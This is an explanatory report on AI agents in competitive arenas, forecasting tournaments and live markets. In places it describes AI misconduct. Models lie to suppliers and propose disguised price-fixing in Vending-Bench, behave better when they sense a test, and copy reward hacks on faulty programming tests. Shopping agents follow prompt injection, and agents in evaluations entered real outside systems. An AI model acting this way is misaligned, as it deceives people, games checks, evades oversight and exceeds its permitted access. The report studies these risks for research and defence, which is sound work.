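Sceptics can reasonably say that these transcripts show a model playing the role of a ruthless businessman. The instructions are to reach the largest possible balance by any means, no real person loses money, and even honest people lie in board games. On this view, deception in a game is acceptable as long as the model can tell games from real life.

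Some of the models' reasoning supports this interpretation. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". But it also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run it suggested a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". That suggestion is harder to explain as innocent play, because the model had already rejected the simulation as an excuse.

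The instructions can't explain the differences between models. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel under the same instructions as Fable 5, and GPT-6 Astra never lied. Much of the difference must come from the models themselves, although part of it could be how each one interprets "whatever it takes". Differences in interpretation would still matter to a company that gives an agent an ambitious sales target without listing everything it must not do.

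Excusing lies that a model tells in simulations is safe only if the model reliably distinguishes simulations from real situations. A model that mistakes a real supplier for a simulated one could cheat a real business.

A model's stated reasons for behaving well are informative too. Andon Labs' earlier post, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, found that Opus 4.8 tended to turn down unethical actions because it feared a penalty. It described colluding with a rival as "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had turned down collusion on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more. Both models stayed honest in these cases, but a model that is worried about penalties may behave differently once it thinks nobody will catch it. (The written reasons may not be the real causes of either model's decisions.)

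Andon Labs offers a similar explanation for Fable 5, which would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud even when testers tried to make it. The company speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not on how much harm it would do. Alternatively, its training may have included many refusals of well-known crimes such as insurance fraud and few examples of subtle dishonesty in negotiations. A test could distinguish between these explanations by giving a model chances to commit obscure frauds that are easy to detect and familiar ones that are hard to detect.

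### When nothing marks the setting as a game

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and this can change their behaviour. A model might lie more freely because it thinks no real person will be harmed, or behave better because it thinks someone is watching. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative evidence of the second effect. Adding one line to a set of instructions to say that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%.

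The same model recognised Vending-Bench. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article on a post by Andon Labs, reports that Fable 5.2 recalled the paper about the test, including how the simulation calculates demand for each product. When a supplier went out of business, the model suspected a trap, and it treated customers' complaints as test questions. It bought in quantities too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. Contamination can therefore affect even a simulation with responsive suppliers. Knowing about the test doesn't seem to have raised the score here, but it makes the model's conduct a poor guide to what it would do in a real shop.

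One way to reduce this problem is to hold the contest in the real world. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems invent businesses and compete to earn the most actual profit. A model can no longer excuse a lie by saying that the customer is imaginary, although it may still guess that it is being compared with other models. So far the businesses have had very few customers whose treatment could be studied. One of the busiest, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. If such businesses grow, any people they deceive will be real, so the testers will need to watch the messages closely enough to stop a lie before it costs someone money.

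## Does success in an arena indicate general capability?

Success in an arena indicates general capability to some extent, but a single result is weak evidence. Models that do well on a wide range of fixed tests also tend to forecast well, and the evidence for such a link is better for forecasting than for games or trading. But one model that led a chess league lost at poker, and rankings in a forecasting tournament reflect developers' work as well as the models they use.

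### What "general" would have to mean

A chess rating indicates general capability only if models with high ratings also tend to do well in other arenas and at ordinary work, such as fixing software or preparing a budget.

Researchers usually measure whether success in an arena indicates general capability with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of fixed tests and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories.

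Mixing models from different years inflates these figures. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so a sample that contains both will show a high correlation even if the tests measure unrelated skills. Comparing models released within a few months of each other is a stricter test of whether the skills are related.

Epoch AI also combines dozens of fixed tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, compared the index with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The index accounted for about 75% of the variation in time horizons, while a typical single test accounted for 62%. METR's tasks are tests too, but they resemble ordinary work much more than chess does. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues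 report no such comparison for Game Arena.

Even a strong correlation between scores on different tasks has two possible explanations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the explanation "deep" if one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and "contingent" if the abilities are separate but scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. In a statistical analysis of benchmark scores, Epoch AI found one dominant component, which captured about half the variation, and a much smaller one that mostly distinguished Claude models from others. Claude models did relatively well at operating software and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents.

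If the deep explanation is right, success at poker should predict success even at a job nobody trained the model to do, whereas under the contingent explanation it should predict success only at tasks developers have also worked on.

Specialised programs such as AlphaGo can succeed in an arena with little general capability. Special training can also let a small language model beat a much larger one, as when a model with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-5 in the *MINDGAMES* competition. A win is better evidence of general capability when the developer did not train the model for that game, but companies rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to check this.

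### Do the same models win at different games?

Eight models played in all three of Game Arena's leagues. The table gives each model's place in the full league.

| Model | Chess (11 models) | Poker (10 models) | Werewolf (8 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 6 | 9 | 6 |
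| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that models' strength is "not consistent across games". Among models that played in both leagues being compared, the rank correlation is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.16 between chess and poker.

Luck in the games can't explain much of the disagreement. In the version of the chess league with set openings, only the top two models swapped places, so the rank correlation with the original was 0.99. The poker results also clearly separate the best players from the worst.

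The small number of models is a bigger problem, because with only ten, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. All ten were leading models in February 2026, so the sample contains none of the very old models that raise the correlations between fixed tests. Adding a few models from 2022 would probably make the correlations between the three games much higher, without providing any new information about the leading models.

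The table does show some sign of a shared ability. GPT-5 mini was weak at everything, and each company's larger or more expensive model ranked above its cheaper one (GPT-5.2 above GPT-5 mini, for example) in 10 of 12 comparisons, although some of the gaps were tiny. Strengths also varied by company. Both Gemini models did much better at chess and Werewolf than at poker, while both Claude models did much better at poker and Werewolf than at chess. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in fixed tests, with a general component and a smaller one that depends on the company.

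Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues plan to combine the games into a single rating, which would depend heavily on which games they included. For example, adding a second poker variant would raise GPT-5.2's rating, while adding a second chess variant would raise Gemini's.

### The same model in another language

A model's strength at a game can also change with the language in which the game is presented. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had three small models, each with roughly 4 billion parameters, play against copies of themselves, with each copy reading the game in a different language. The models played 518,400 matches across six games and eight languages. If language made no difference, the two copies would win equally often.

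English was strong for all three models, and Hebrew was among the weakest languages. Each language's score was its wins minus losses, divided by the number of games and averaged over the opposing languages, so scores could range from −1 to 1. When the model Qwen3-4B played Colonel Blotto, the gap between its best and worst languages was 1.48, out of a possible 2. In Kuhn Poker, a simplified poker game, the gap averaged only 0.13 across the three models.

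The game of Nim, in which players take objects from piles, shows one way this can happen. A known formula gives the winning move. Two of the models mentioned the formula much less often in Arabic and Hebrew, and won less often. When they did mention it in those languages, it was mostly in games where they had switched to Latin script partway through their reasoning. The models had learned the formula but often failed to recall it in Arabic and Hebrew.

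Models sometimes did better when they reasoned in a language they were stronger in. Gemma 4 scored −0.22 at noughts and crosses in German and +0.25 in English. When it read the game in German but reasoned in English, it scored +0.20.

A league held only in English may therefore overstate how well a model plays in Hebrew. These models were all very small, so the largest models may be more consistent. Cheng and colleagues also found that, for each model, results in a language correlated with scores on a fixed knowledge test in that language, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.92. The test did not predict how evenly a model would perform across languages. Gemma had the lowest average score on it but the smallest differences between languages in the games.

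### Does forecasting track general ability more closely?

The Forecasting Research Institute calls forecasting "a valuable proxy for general intelligence" in *How well can large language models predict the future?* It argues that a good forecast requires several skills at once, including gathering data, working out causes and handling probabilities. In a related argument, De Neufville says he had doubted that language models could reach insights near the edge of human knowledge, but changed his mind partly because they began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

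Some measurements suggest that success in an arena indicates general capability. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, report a rank correlation of 0.68 between ForecastBench scores and the Epoch index across 23 models, the same as the typical correlation between fixed tests in different categories. With so few models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.85, and differences in release date probably inflate the reported correlation.

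Some forecasts also reflect little skill, because models can copy the market prices they see. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions.

Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about worlds that have no markets. They use Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players build rival civilisations, and stop each game at turn 60. A model reads a report on the world so far and answers questions such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. They then continue the game to get the answer. For questions 30 turns ahead, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.63 with both the Epoch index and accuracy on ForecastBench's questions about real data. Across all forecast distances, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.43 respectively. The ability to forecast in an invented world therefore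 overlaps with the ability to forecast in the real one, and both overlap with the skills that fixed tests measure.

### When better models forecast worse

The same research group found an exception in *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), which asked models for a range of values instead of a yes-or-no probability. On Freeciv questions, models with higher index scores did better when forecasting 30 turns ahead (correlation +0.67) but worse at 210 turns (−0.42).

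The difference comes from the scoring rule. Suppose two forecasters each give a 40% chance of more than 1,000 cases of a disease, and only 200 people fall ill. Both get a Brier score of 0.16. But one also gave a 10% chance of more than 5,000 cases, and the other a 10% chance of more than 500,000. The continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold, penalises the second forecaster far more. On yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv worlds, more capable models still did better (+0.45).

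Merrill and colleagues traced the problem to growth that accelerates and then suddenly falls. More capable models recognised the acceleration and extended it too far. In simulated epidemics, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, compared with +0.61 when growth was steady before a similar fall. The correlation also reversed in forecasts based on United States measles records from 1928 to 1962, going from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for those 20 weeks ahead.

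The models usually saw only unlabelled numbers, unlike in most real forecasting. Telling them that a series showed COVID-19 cases in a particular country changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but labels made no difference for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 considered that Brazilian prices might stabilise, then gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high. Yes-or-no tournaments would not reveal such errors, so good results in them don't show that a model can forecast how bad an epidemic might get.

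### How the arenas compare

Forecasting has the best-documented link with general ability, but the link is less useful for ranking the newest models. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots against one another. GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 points, the newer GPT-5.2 came third with 8.6, and the older o3 was just behind with 8.5. The margins of error for first and twelfth place overlapped.

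For trading, the noise is so large that a low correlation says little. Random error reduces the correlation that researchers can observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

A test's reliability is the correlation between its results and those of a repeat of the same test. Even if trading skill depended entirely on general ability, a short contest with a reliability of 0.1 would have a correlation of only 0.3 with a general index whose reliability was 0.9. The trading contests of 2025 and 2026 were short, so their reliability is probably low, and their rankings often contradicted one another. These contests can't show whether trading skill depends on general ability.

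Chess and poker leagues with many games are much more reliable, so the disagreement between them probably reflects real differences in skill. But nobody has tested one large set of models of similar age on forecasting, games and trading. The ForecastBench-Sim sample included models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo, whereas Game Arena's models were all recent. That difference may explain some of forecasting's apparent advantage.

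### Ranking the model or the scaffold

A forecasting tournament ranks whole systems. The winner in spring 2026, GreeneiBot2, gathered news from several search services, also used GPT-5 to search, took screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question, and combined several runs. Its win should be credited to its developer and the services it used, not to one model alone.

Ranking models by their bots' scores can put the weaker model first. Suppose a bot built on model A scores 18 and one built on model B scores 14. If A's scaffold adds 7 points and B's adds only 1, then B is the better model, by 13 points to 11. An observer can't tell this from the final scores. A fair comparison would run both models in both scaffolds, because a scaffold may suit one model better than the other.

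Metaculus's contest between its own bots comes closer to this, because nearly all of them used the same simple instructions. However, results obtained with simple instructions may understate the ability of a model that is unusually good at using tools. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves performance as much as nine months of progress in models, which suggests how much a simple setup can miss.

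Scaffolds matter more to a ranking when the models are alike. After the fall 2025 tournament, Metaculus observed that scaffold choices made a much larger difference once everyone was using leading models. If every entrant uses the same model, the model can't explain why some rank higher than others, no matter how much their accuracy depends on it.

Unanswered questions also distort the ranking. In spring, FutureSearch's bot came 41st because it answered only 51 questions, though its average score would have put it in the top five.

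### Are people already near the limit?

Computers became far better than people at chess, but this may not happen in forecasting. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue against worrying about superintelligence in the near term, predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think this is especially true of teams of people with simple automated tools. Their reasoning, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, is that some error is unavoidable because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to the smallest error possible.

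If the available evidence gives an event a 70% chance, the lowest expected Brier score a forecaster can achieve is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Better evidence can lower that minimum. Suppose polls justify a forecast of 70% in each of a group of elections, but a forecaster with better evidence can tell that the candidate has a 90% chance in half of them and a 50% chance in the rest. The expected score then falls to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument therefore depends on how much useful evidence skilled people miss.

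Scott Alexander wrote in July 2026 that he generally disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan but had found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He proposed it as a test case. If AI reaches the level of the best people and then stops improving, Kapoor and Narayanan may be right about other skills as well. If it goes far beyond that level, people should worry that it will do the same elsewhere. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

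The 2026 results do not settle the question. Metaculus's Pro forecasters are close to the opponents Kapoor and Narayanan specified, since they are skilled, work as a team and can use software. The best bots nearly tied with them in both spring and summer, and Wilson found that the change in score between the two seasons was well within chance (p = 0.784). We would expect two near-ties if both sides were near the limit of forecasting accuracy, but also if the bots were in the middle of overtaking the Pros. Many of the questions concerned business or technology, so the overall scores are not a clean test of geopolitical forecasting.

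ForecastBench's questions about data series provide some evidence that AI can outperform humans. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for these questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute judged that many AI systems are probably better than superforecasters at answering them. But looking up a lot of data helps on these questions, and the human forecasts date from 2024.

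Agreement between good forecasters also does not prove that they have reached the limit of possible accuracy. Alexander asked two AI systems for the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and they answered 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5–10%. All three may have been close to the best possible estimate, or they may have relied on the same published evidence and missed the same things.

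Alexander's test has a weakness, which is that the Pros use AI as well. If better models improve both sides equally, the gap could stay near zero while forecasts become much more accurate, so researchers would need to track accuracy as well as the gap. Simulated worlds could help to locate the limit. Lee and colleagues suggest running the same Freeciv world many times with different random numbers. If a civilisation passes 25 cities in 70% of the runs, a forecast of 55% has an expected Brier score of about 0.233, of which 0.21 is unavoidable. (Some of the rest may also be unavoidable for a forecaster who sees only the written report, because the report leaves out part of the game.)

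These worlds have no useful human standard yet. In a pilot with ten people and 24 questions, the group's combined forecasts were about as accurate as assigning equal probability to every possible answer.

If AI does come to forecast much better than the Pros, Kapoor and Narayanan will have been wrong about forecasting. Whether AI would then surpass people at other skills depends partly on whether the deep explanation of general capability is right. If the contingent explanation is right instead, AI companies might have to work on each skill separately.

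Kapoor and Narayanan make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised more donations than professional canvassers, but this only partly tests the prediction. Although a donation costs money, someone who cares about the charity may be glad to have given it.

### What fixed tests do better

Fixed tests isolate a skill better than arenas do. In Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, a model can't gain points because its opponent blundered or lose them because of a mistake 20 moves earlier. Lee and colleagues included a small fixed test in their forecasting benchmark to distinguish bad judgement from misreading the report's tables. They asked the models about facts already in the report, such as how many cities a civilisation had at turn 60. All nine of the models they examined closely answered almost perfectly, so trouble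 reading the report can't explain their poor forecasts.

A researcher can also repeat a fixed test whenever the model is available, which isn't possible with a live forecasting tournament. For example, a company that changes a model's instructions can test the model on the same 100 chess positions before and after the change and see which answers differ.

Finally, a fixed test has an absolute scale, while a chess rating depends on the other players in the league. ForecastBench's index, which Epoch AI describes as running from 0% for the worst possible forecasts to 100% for perfect ones, partly shares the advantage of an absolute scale. But the questions change from round to round, so the reliability of comparisons between years depends on how well scores are adjusted for question difficulty.

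## What can go wrong when AI agents trade in live markets?

A faulty trading agent can lose its owner's money. Large groups of agents can also harm people who have never used one, for example by all selling at once, keeping prices high without agreeing to, or acting on the same false news. Most evidence on how language models would behave comes from simulations, because few large firms let them trade. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee reported little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI for core trading, but judged that the risks were likely to grow (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

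Small investors have moved faster. By September 2026 the US brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents could trade, according to Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

### Runaway losses and crashes

Automated trading caused expensive accidents long before language models. On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had failed to copy new software to one of Knight's eight servers. The old code on that server did not recognise when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending more orders, turning 212 customer orders into about four million trades.

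The flash crash of May 6, 2010 involved many firms. US share prices fell by about 9% and mostly recovered within the hour. According to the official report, a fund's program sold about $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures contracts. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. A five-second pause on the futures exchange gave other buyers time to return.

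Wang and Saxena tested whether language models could cause a similar crash. They first showed three models a position of 300 shares and an unsourced headline about a fraud investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, the models nearly always sold the whole position.

The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in one stock priced at $100. Each agent held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes and followed the selling habits measured in the first test. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. After the fake headline, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

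A rough calculation shows why so few agents are enough. If 400 agents sell 120,000 shares in four minutes, they sell 500 a second. The other traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100, so the price has to fall by about $6.25 before buying matches selling. In the simulation it fell further, by about 9.6% on average, because large orders arrived in clumps and each sale moved the price more as trading became volatile.

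The agents can also worsen a crash they did not start. The table shows the average largest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents under different protections.

| | After a fake headline | In a crash started by other traders |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| AI agents, no protection | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Agents wait for a second news source | 0.1% | 17.3% |
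| Agents stop trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause is modelled on the one US exchanges use for large shares. It starts if the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a 5% band around its average over the previous five minutes. After the fake headline, the agents sold over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price and the pause never started. The automatic freeze works better because it reacts to a sharp fall within one minute and doesn't wait for a language model to reply.

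Stop-loss orders, a more familiar protection, made matters much worse in Wang and Saxena's simulation. A stop-loss order automatically sells a position once its price falls to a chosen level. The first of these sales pushed the price down far enough to trigger others, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. An agent that has lost too much should therefore stop trading rather than sell everything.

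DeepSeek agents deepened a crash started by other traders to 35.9% when they made a decision every minute instead of every four minutes.

These results depend heavily on timing. When the agents' decision intervals varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash after the headline in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. Real markets are also usually deeper than the simulated one. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Robinhood's reported number of agent accounts is about 100 times that, but each of the 1,500 agents would need to hold about $30,000 of the same share and react to the same headline. The simulation shows how a crash could happen but is poor evidence of its likelihood.

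### Agents that act alike

Agents can make the same trade without copying one another if they use the same model, follow similar instructions or read the same news. For example, the 50 Claude Opus accounts that all bought TSMC in October 2026 shared a model.

As with teams of forecasting bots, adding more agents reduces only the errors that they do not share. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a formula. If each agent's error has variance σ², and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, then for N agents:

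variance of the average error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

In an experiment with seven language models, Ross and colleagues estimated that a single model's error had a variance of 0.021, of which 0.010 (ρσ²) was shared across models. Averaging more models doesn't reduce the shared part. The square root of 0.010/0.021 is about 0.69, so the error of even a very large group's average would be about 69% as big as one model's.

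More capable models also behaved more alike, after the analysis removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the share's true value. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 21 pairs came from just seven models, each appearing in six pairs.

Acting alike is useful when the agents are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which a share's true value changed suddenly, and every agent could see an estimate of that value. The price followed the true value more closely as the researchers replaced more of the traders with language models.

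The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's information, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. This was a harsh test because the comments told the agents to trade on the lower value and they read nothing that contradicted the comments, whereas real investors usually see some disagreement.

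Mixing different models gives only limited protection against crashes. When Wang and Saxena divided their agents equally among DeepSeek, Gemini and Luna, the fake headline still caused a crash in 92% of runs with 200 agents. But when other traders started the crash, the mixture deepened it to only 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone, because Luna did not sell when prices fell.

The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that AI trading strategies could lead firms to hold similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor, repeated the concern about AI agents in her speech *Agents of change* and suggested that markets might need a switch to limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a crash. The Bank is also a partner in *Project Logos* (2026), a project of the Bank for International Settlements,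 which is owned by central banks. The project will let central banks observe language models managing portfolios in a simulated market.

### Collusion without an agreement

Two sellers can keep prices high without ever discussing it, if each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day at a high price. A shop that undercuts its rival earns $18 that day, but the rival then cuts its own price and both earn $5 a day from then on. If a dollar tomorrow is worth δ dollars today, the high price pays better when:

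10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 5δ/(1 − δ)

This is true when δ is at least 8/13, or about 0.62. Shops that change prices daily and care about next month's profits easily meet this condition.

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs could learn to collude on prices by trial and error. Each program kept a table of estimated long-run profits for each price it could charge, given the prices that it and its rival had charged last time. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried a random one, and updated the estimate after seeing its profit. The programs could not communicate, yet their profits typically ended up 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

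Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price. This is good evidence that the programs had learned to punish price cuts and had not just failed to learn that undercutting was profitable. But learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market that never changed, and few real markets are that stable.

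Language models need less practice. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave GPT-4 control of prices in a similar simulated market, and it reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes to its instructions affected how high prices went, although no version mentioned collusion. A company could therefore cause the problem with an ordinary request to focus on long-run profit.

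In share trading, collusion means trading cautiously on private information. A trader who knows that a share is underpriced can buy aggressively, but this raises the price and reveals the information. If every informed trader buys cautiously, the price stays too low for longer and they all earn more at other investors' expense.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found two ways for simulated learning traders to reach this outcome. When there was little random trading by others, a program could infer from the price that a rival had traded too aggressively, and retaliate. When there was a lot, retaliation was impractical, but the programs still became cautious. After an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, a program would often stop trading aggressively and never learn that doing so was profitable on average. Regulators who look only for retaliation would miss this second route.

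There is little evidence yet of either kind among AI agents in real markets. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes collusion without communication as a plausible risk rather than an observed one. Such collusion may also be harder to prove than the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, where the models left a record by emailing each other proposed prices. Competition law generally prohibits agreements, and programs that respond only to public prices may never make one.

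### Manipulation of agents and of markets

Anyone who can write something an agent will read may influence its decisions. To test this, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market in *Magentic Marketplace*. Some AI agents shopped for customers, and others represented restaurants or building contractors. A typical customer might want a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with live music. The shopping agent had to search, ask about prices and facilities, and pay for the best offer.

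Some of the businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as invented awards and reviews or warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to an AI system in text it is supposed to treat only as information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models often paid the manipulative businesses, and prompt injection sometimes led them to send every payment to the businesses that used it.

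An honest business could also win customers just by replying first. All the models accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices.

More choice did not solve this problem. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. These models are more than a year old, and shopping differs from trading, so the exact figures may not apply to current trading agents. But like shopping agents, trading agents have to read text from strangers, often under time pressure.

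An attacker can use other people's agents to manipulate a market without hacking them. Suppose the attacker borrows 1,000 shares and sells them at $100, then publishes a false report. If agents sell in response and the price falls to $91, the attacker can buy the shares back and keep $9,000. The agents' owners lose money because their agents sold at the low price.

False reports moved markets before AI agents existed. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena showed three models a version of it with another company's name, and all three sold every time. They also tested a false message about explosions at the White House, which hackers had posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Gemini often recognised the hoax when the message named Barack Obama, and sold only 28% of the time, but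 it sold 96% of the time when the researchers replaced his name with "the President". Gemini had apparently remembered the old hoax, which would not help it recognise a new one.

Luna was more careful. It usually held its shares after the 2013 message and wrote that the report needed confirmation. But it sold in response to the invented fraud investigation, so a model that is cautious about one kind of story may not be cautious about another.

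In prediction markets, a trader may also be able to profit by changing the event being bet on. A trader who buys 10,000 contracts at 20 cents each gains $8,000 if the event happens, and so can profit if making it happen costs less than that. Some events are very easy to influence. In October 2025, people were betting on which words Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, would mention on a call with investors. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended the call by reading out several of them.

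A trader can win a bet by influencing the event itself or the evidence used to settle it. For example, a weather contract depends on an official temperature reading, so someone who warms the thermometer can win without changing the weather. An AI agent that can only trade has few ways to influence either. One that can also send emails, publish posts or hire people has many more, and an instruction to maximise profit gives it a reason to use them.

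### Testing agents on the real world

Testing agents in an arena can cause harm if they can act outside it. This happened several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations.

Both companies responded by restricting internet access. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, after finding that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites. In November, OpenAI announced that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

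These restrictions conflict with what makes a live arena useful. An agent cannot forecast next week's election well without recent news, and it cannot place real trades without a connection to an exchange. If organisers replace both with recorded data, they avoid the danger but bring back the risk that the answers are in the model's training data.

A reasonable compromise for forecasting is to have a separate program collect the news and pass it to the model as text, and have the model return only a probability. Metaculus's simple bots already work roughly this way. The model doesn't need to operate a website, but it also can't plan its own research, so the test may understate what it could do with better tools.

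Live trading is hard to contain because each order affects other people. Paper trading, which simulates orders, removes that effect, but it usually lets an agent buy at prices no real seller is offering. Organisers who want to test real trading have to accept some contact with the outside world and limit what the agent can do.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also learn bad behaviour from one another during a test. One example is reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents.

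Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty and no correct program could pass it. An agent could honestly submit a correct program and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty. It could also cheat by writing code designed to pass the test, which the instructions prohibited.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In one experiment with teams, agents could see their teammates' earlier work and whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

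Agents can copy a cheat even after a reviewer rejects it. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats copied them, because the rejected code had shown them a method that worked. Warnings from honest teammates were more effective. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

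Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid cautions that the differences between models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5.

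All of these tasks involved programming, so they do not show that trading agents would behave the same way. The closest equivalent in trading would be a group of agents that share a record of profitable trades. If one agent made money by spreading a false rumour, the others could see in the record both the method and the profit. To prevent this, an organiser would have to remove the trade from the record as well as punish the agent.

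### What Prediction Arena's safeguards cover

Prediction Arena, the contest in which six models lost real money on Kalshi, had safeguards against these hazards. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent a separate $10,000 account. Agents could not borrow or move money between accounts, and could put no more than 15% of their account's value into any one market. They could use only approved tools for trading, searching the web and taking notes. People also monitored the contest.

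| Safeguard | Main hazard it limits | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts, no borrowing | Losses beyond $10,000 per agent | Several agents make the same trade |
| 15% limit per market | One disastrous bet | Several related bets fail together |
| Approved tools only | Actions on outside systems | False news or hidden instructions mislead an agent |
| Human monitoring | A fault that continues for hours | A sudden loss before anyone reacts |

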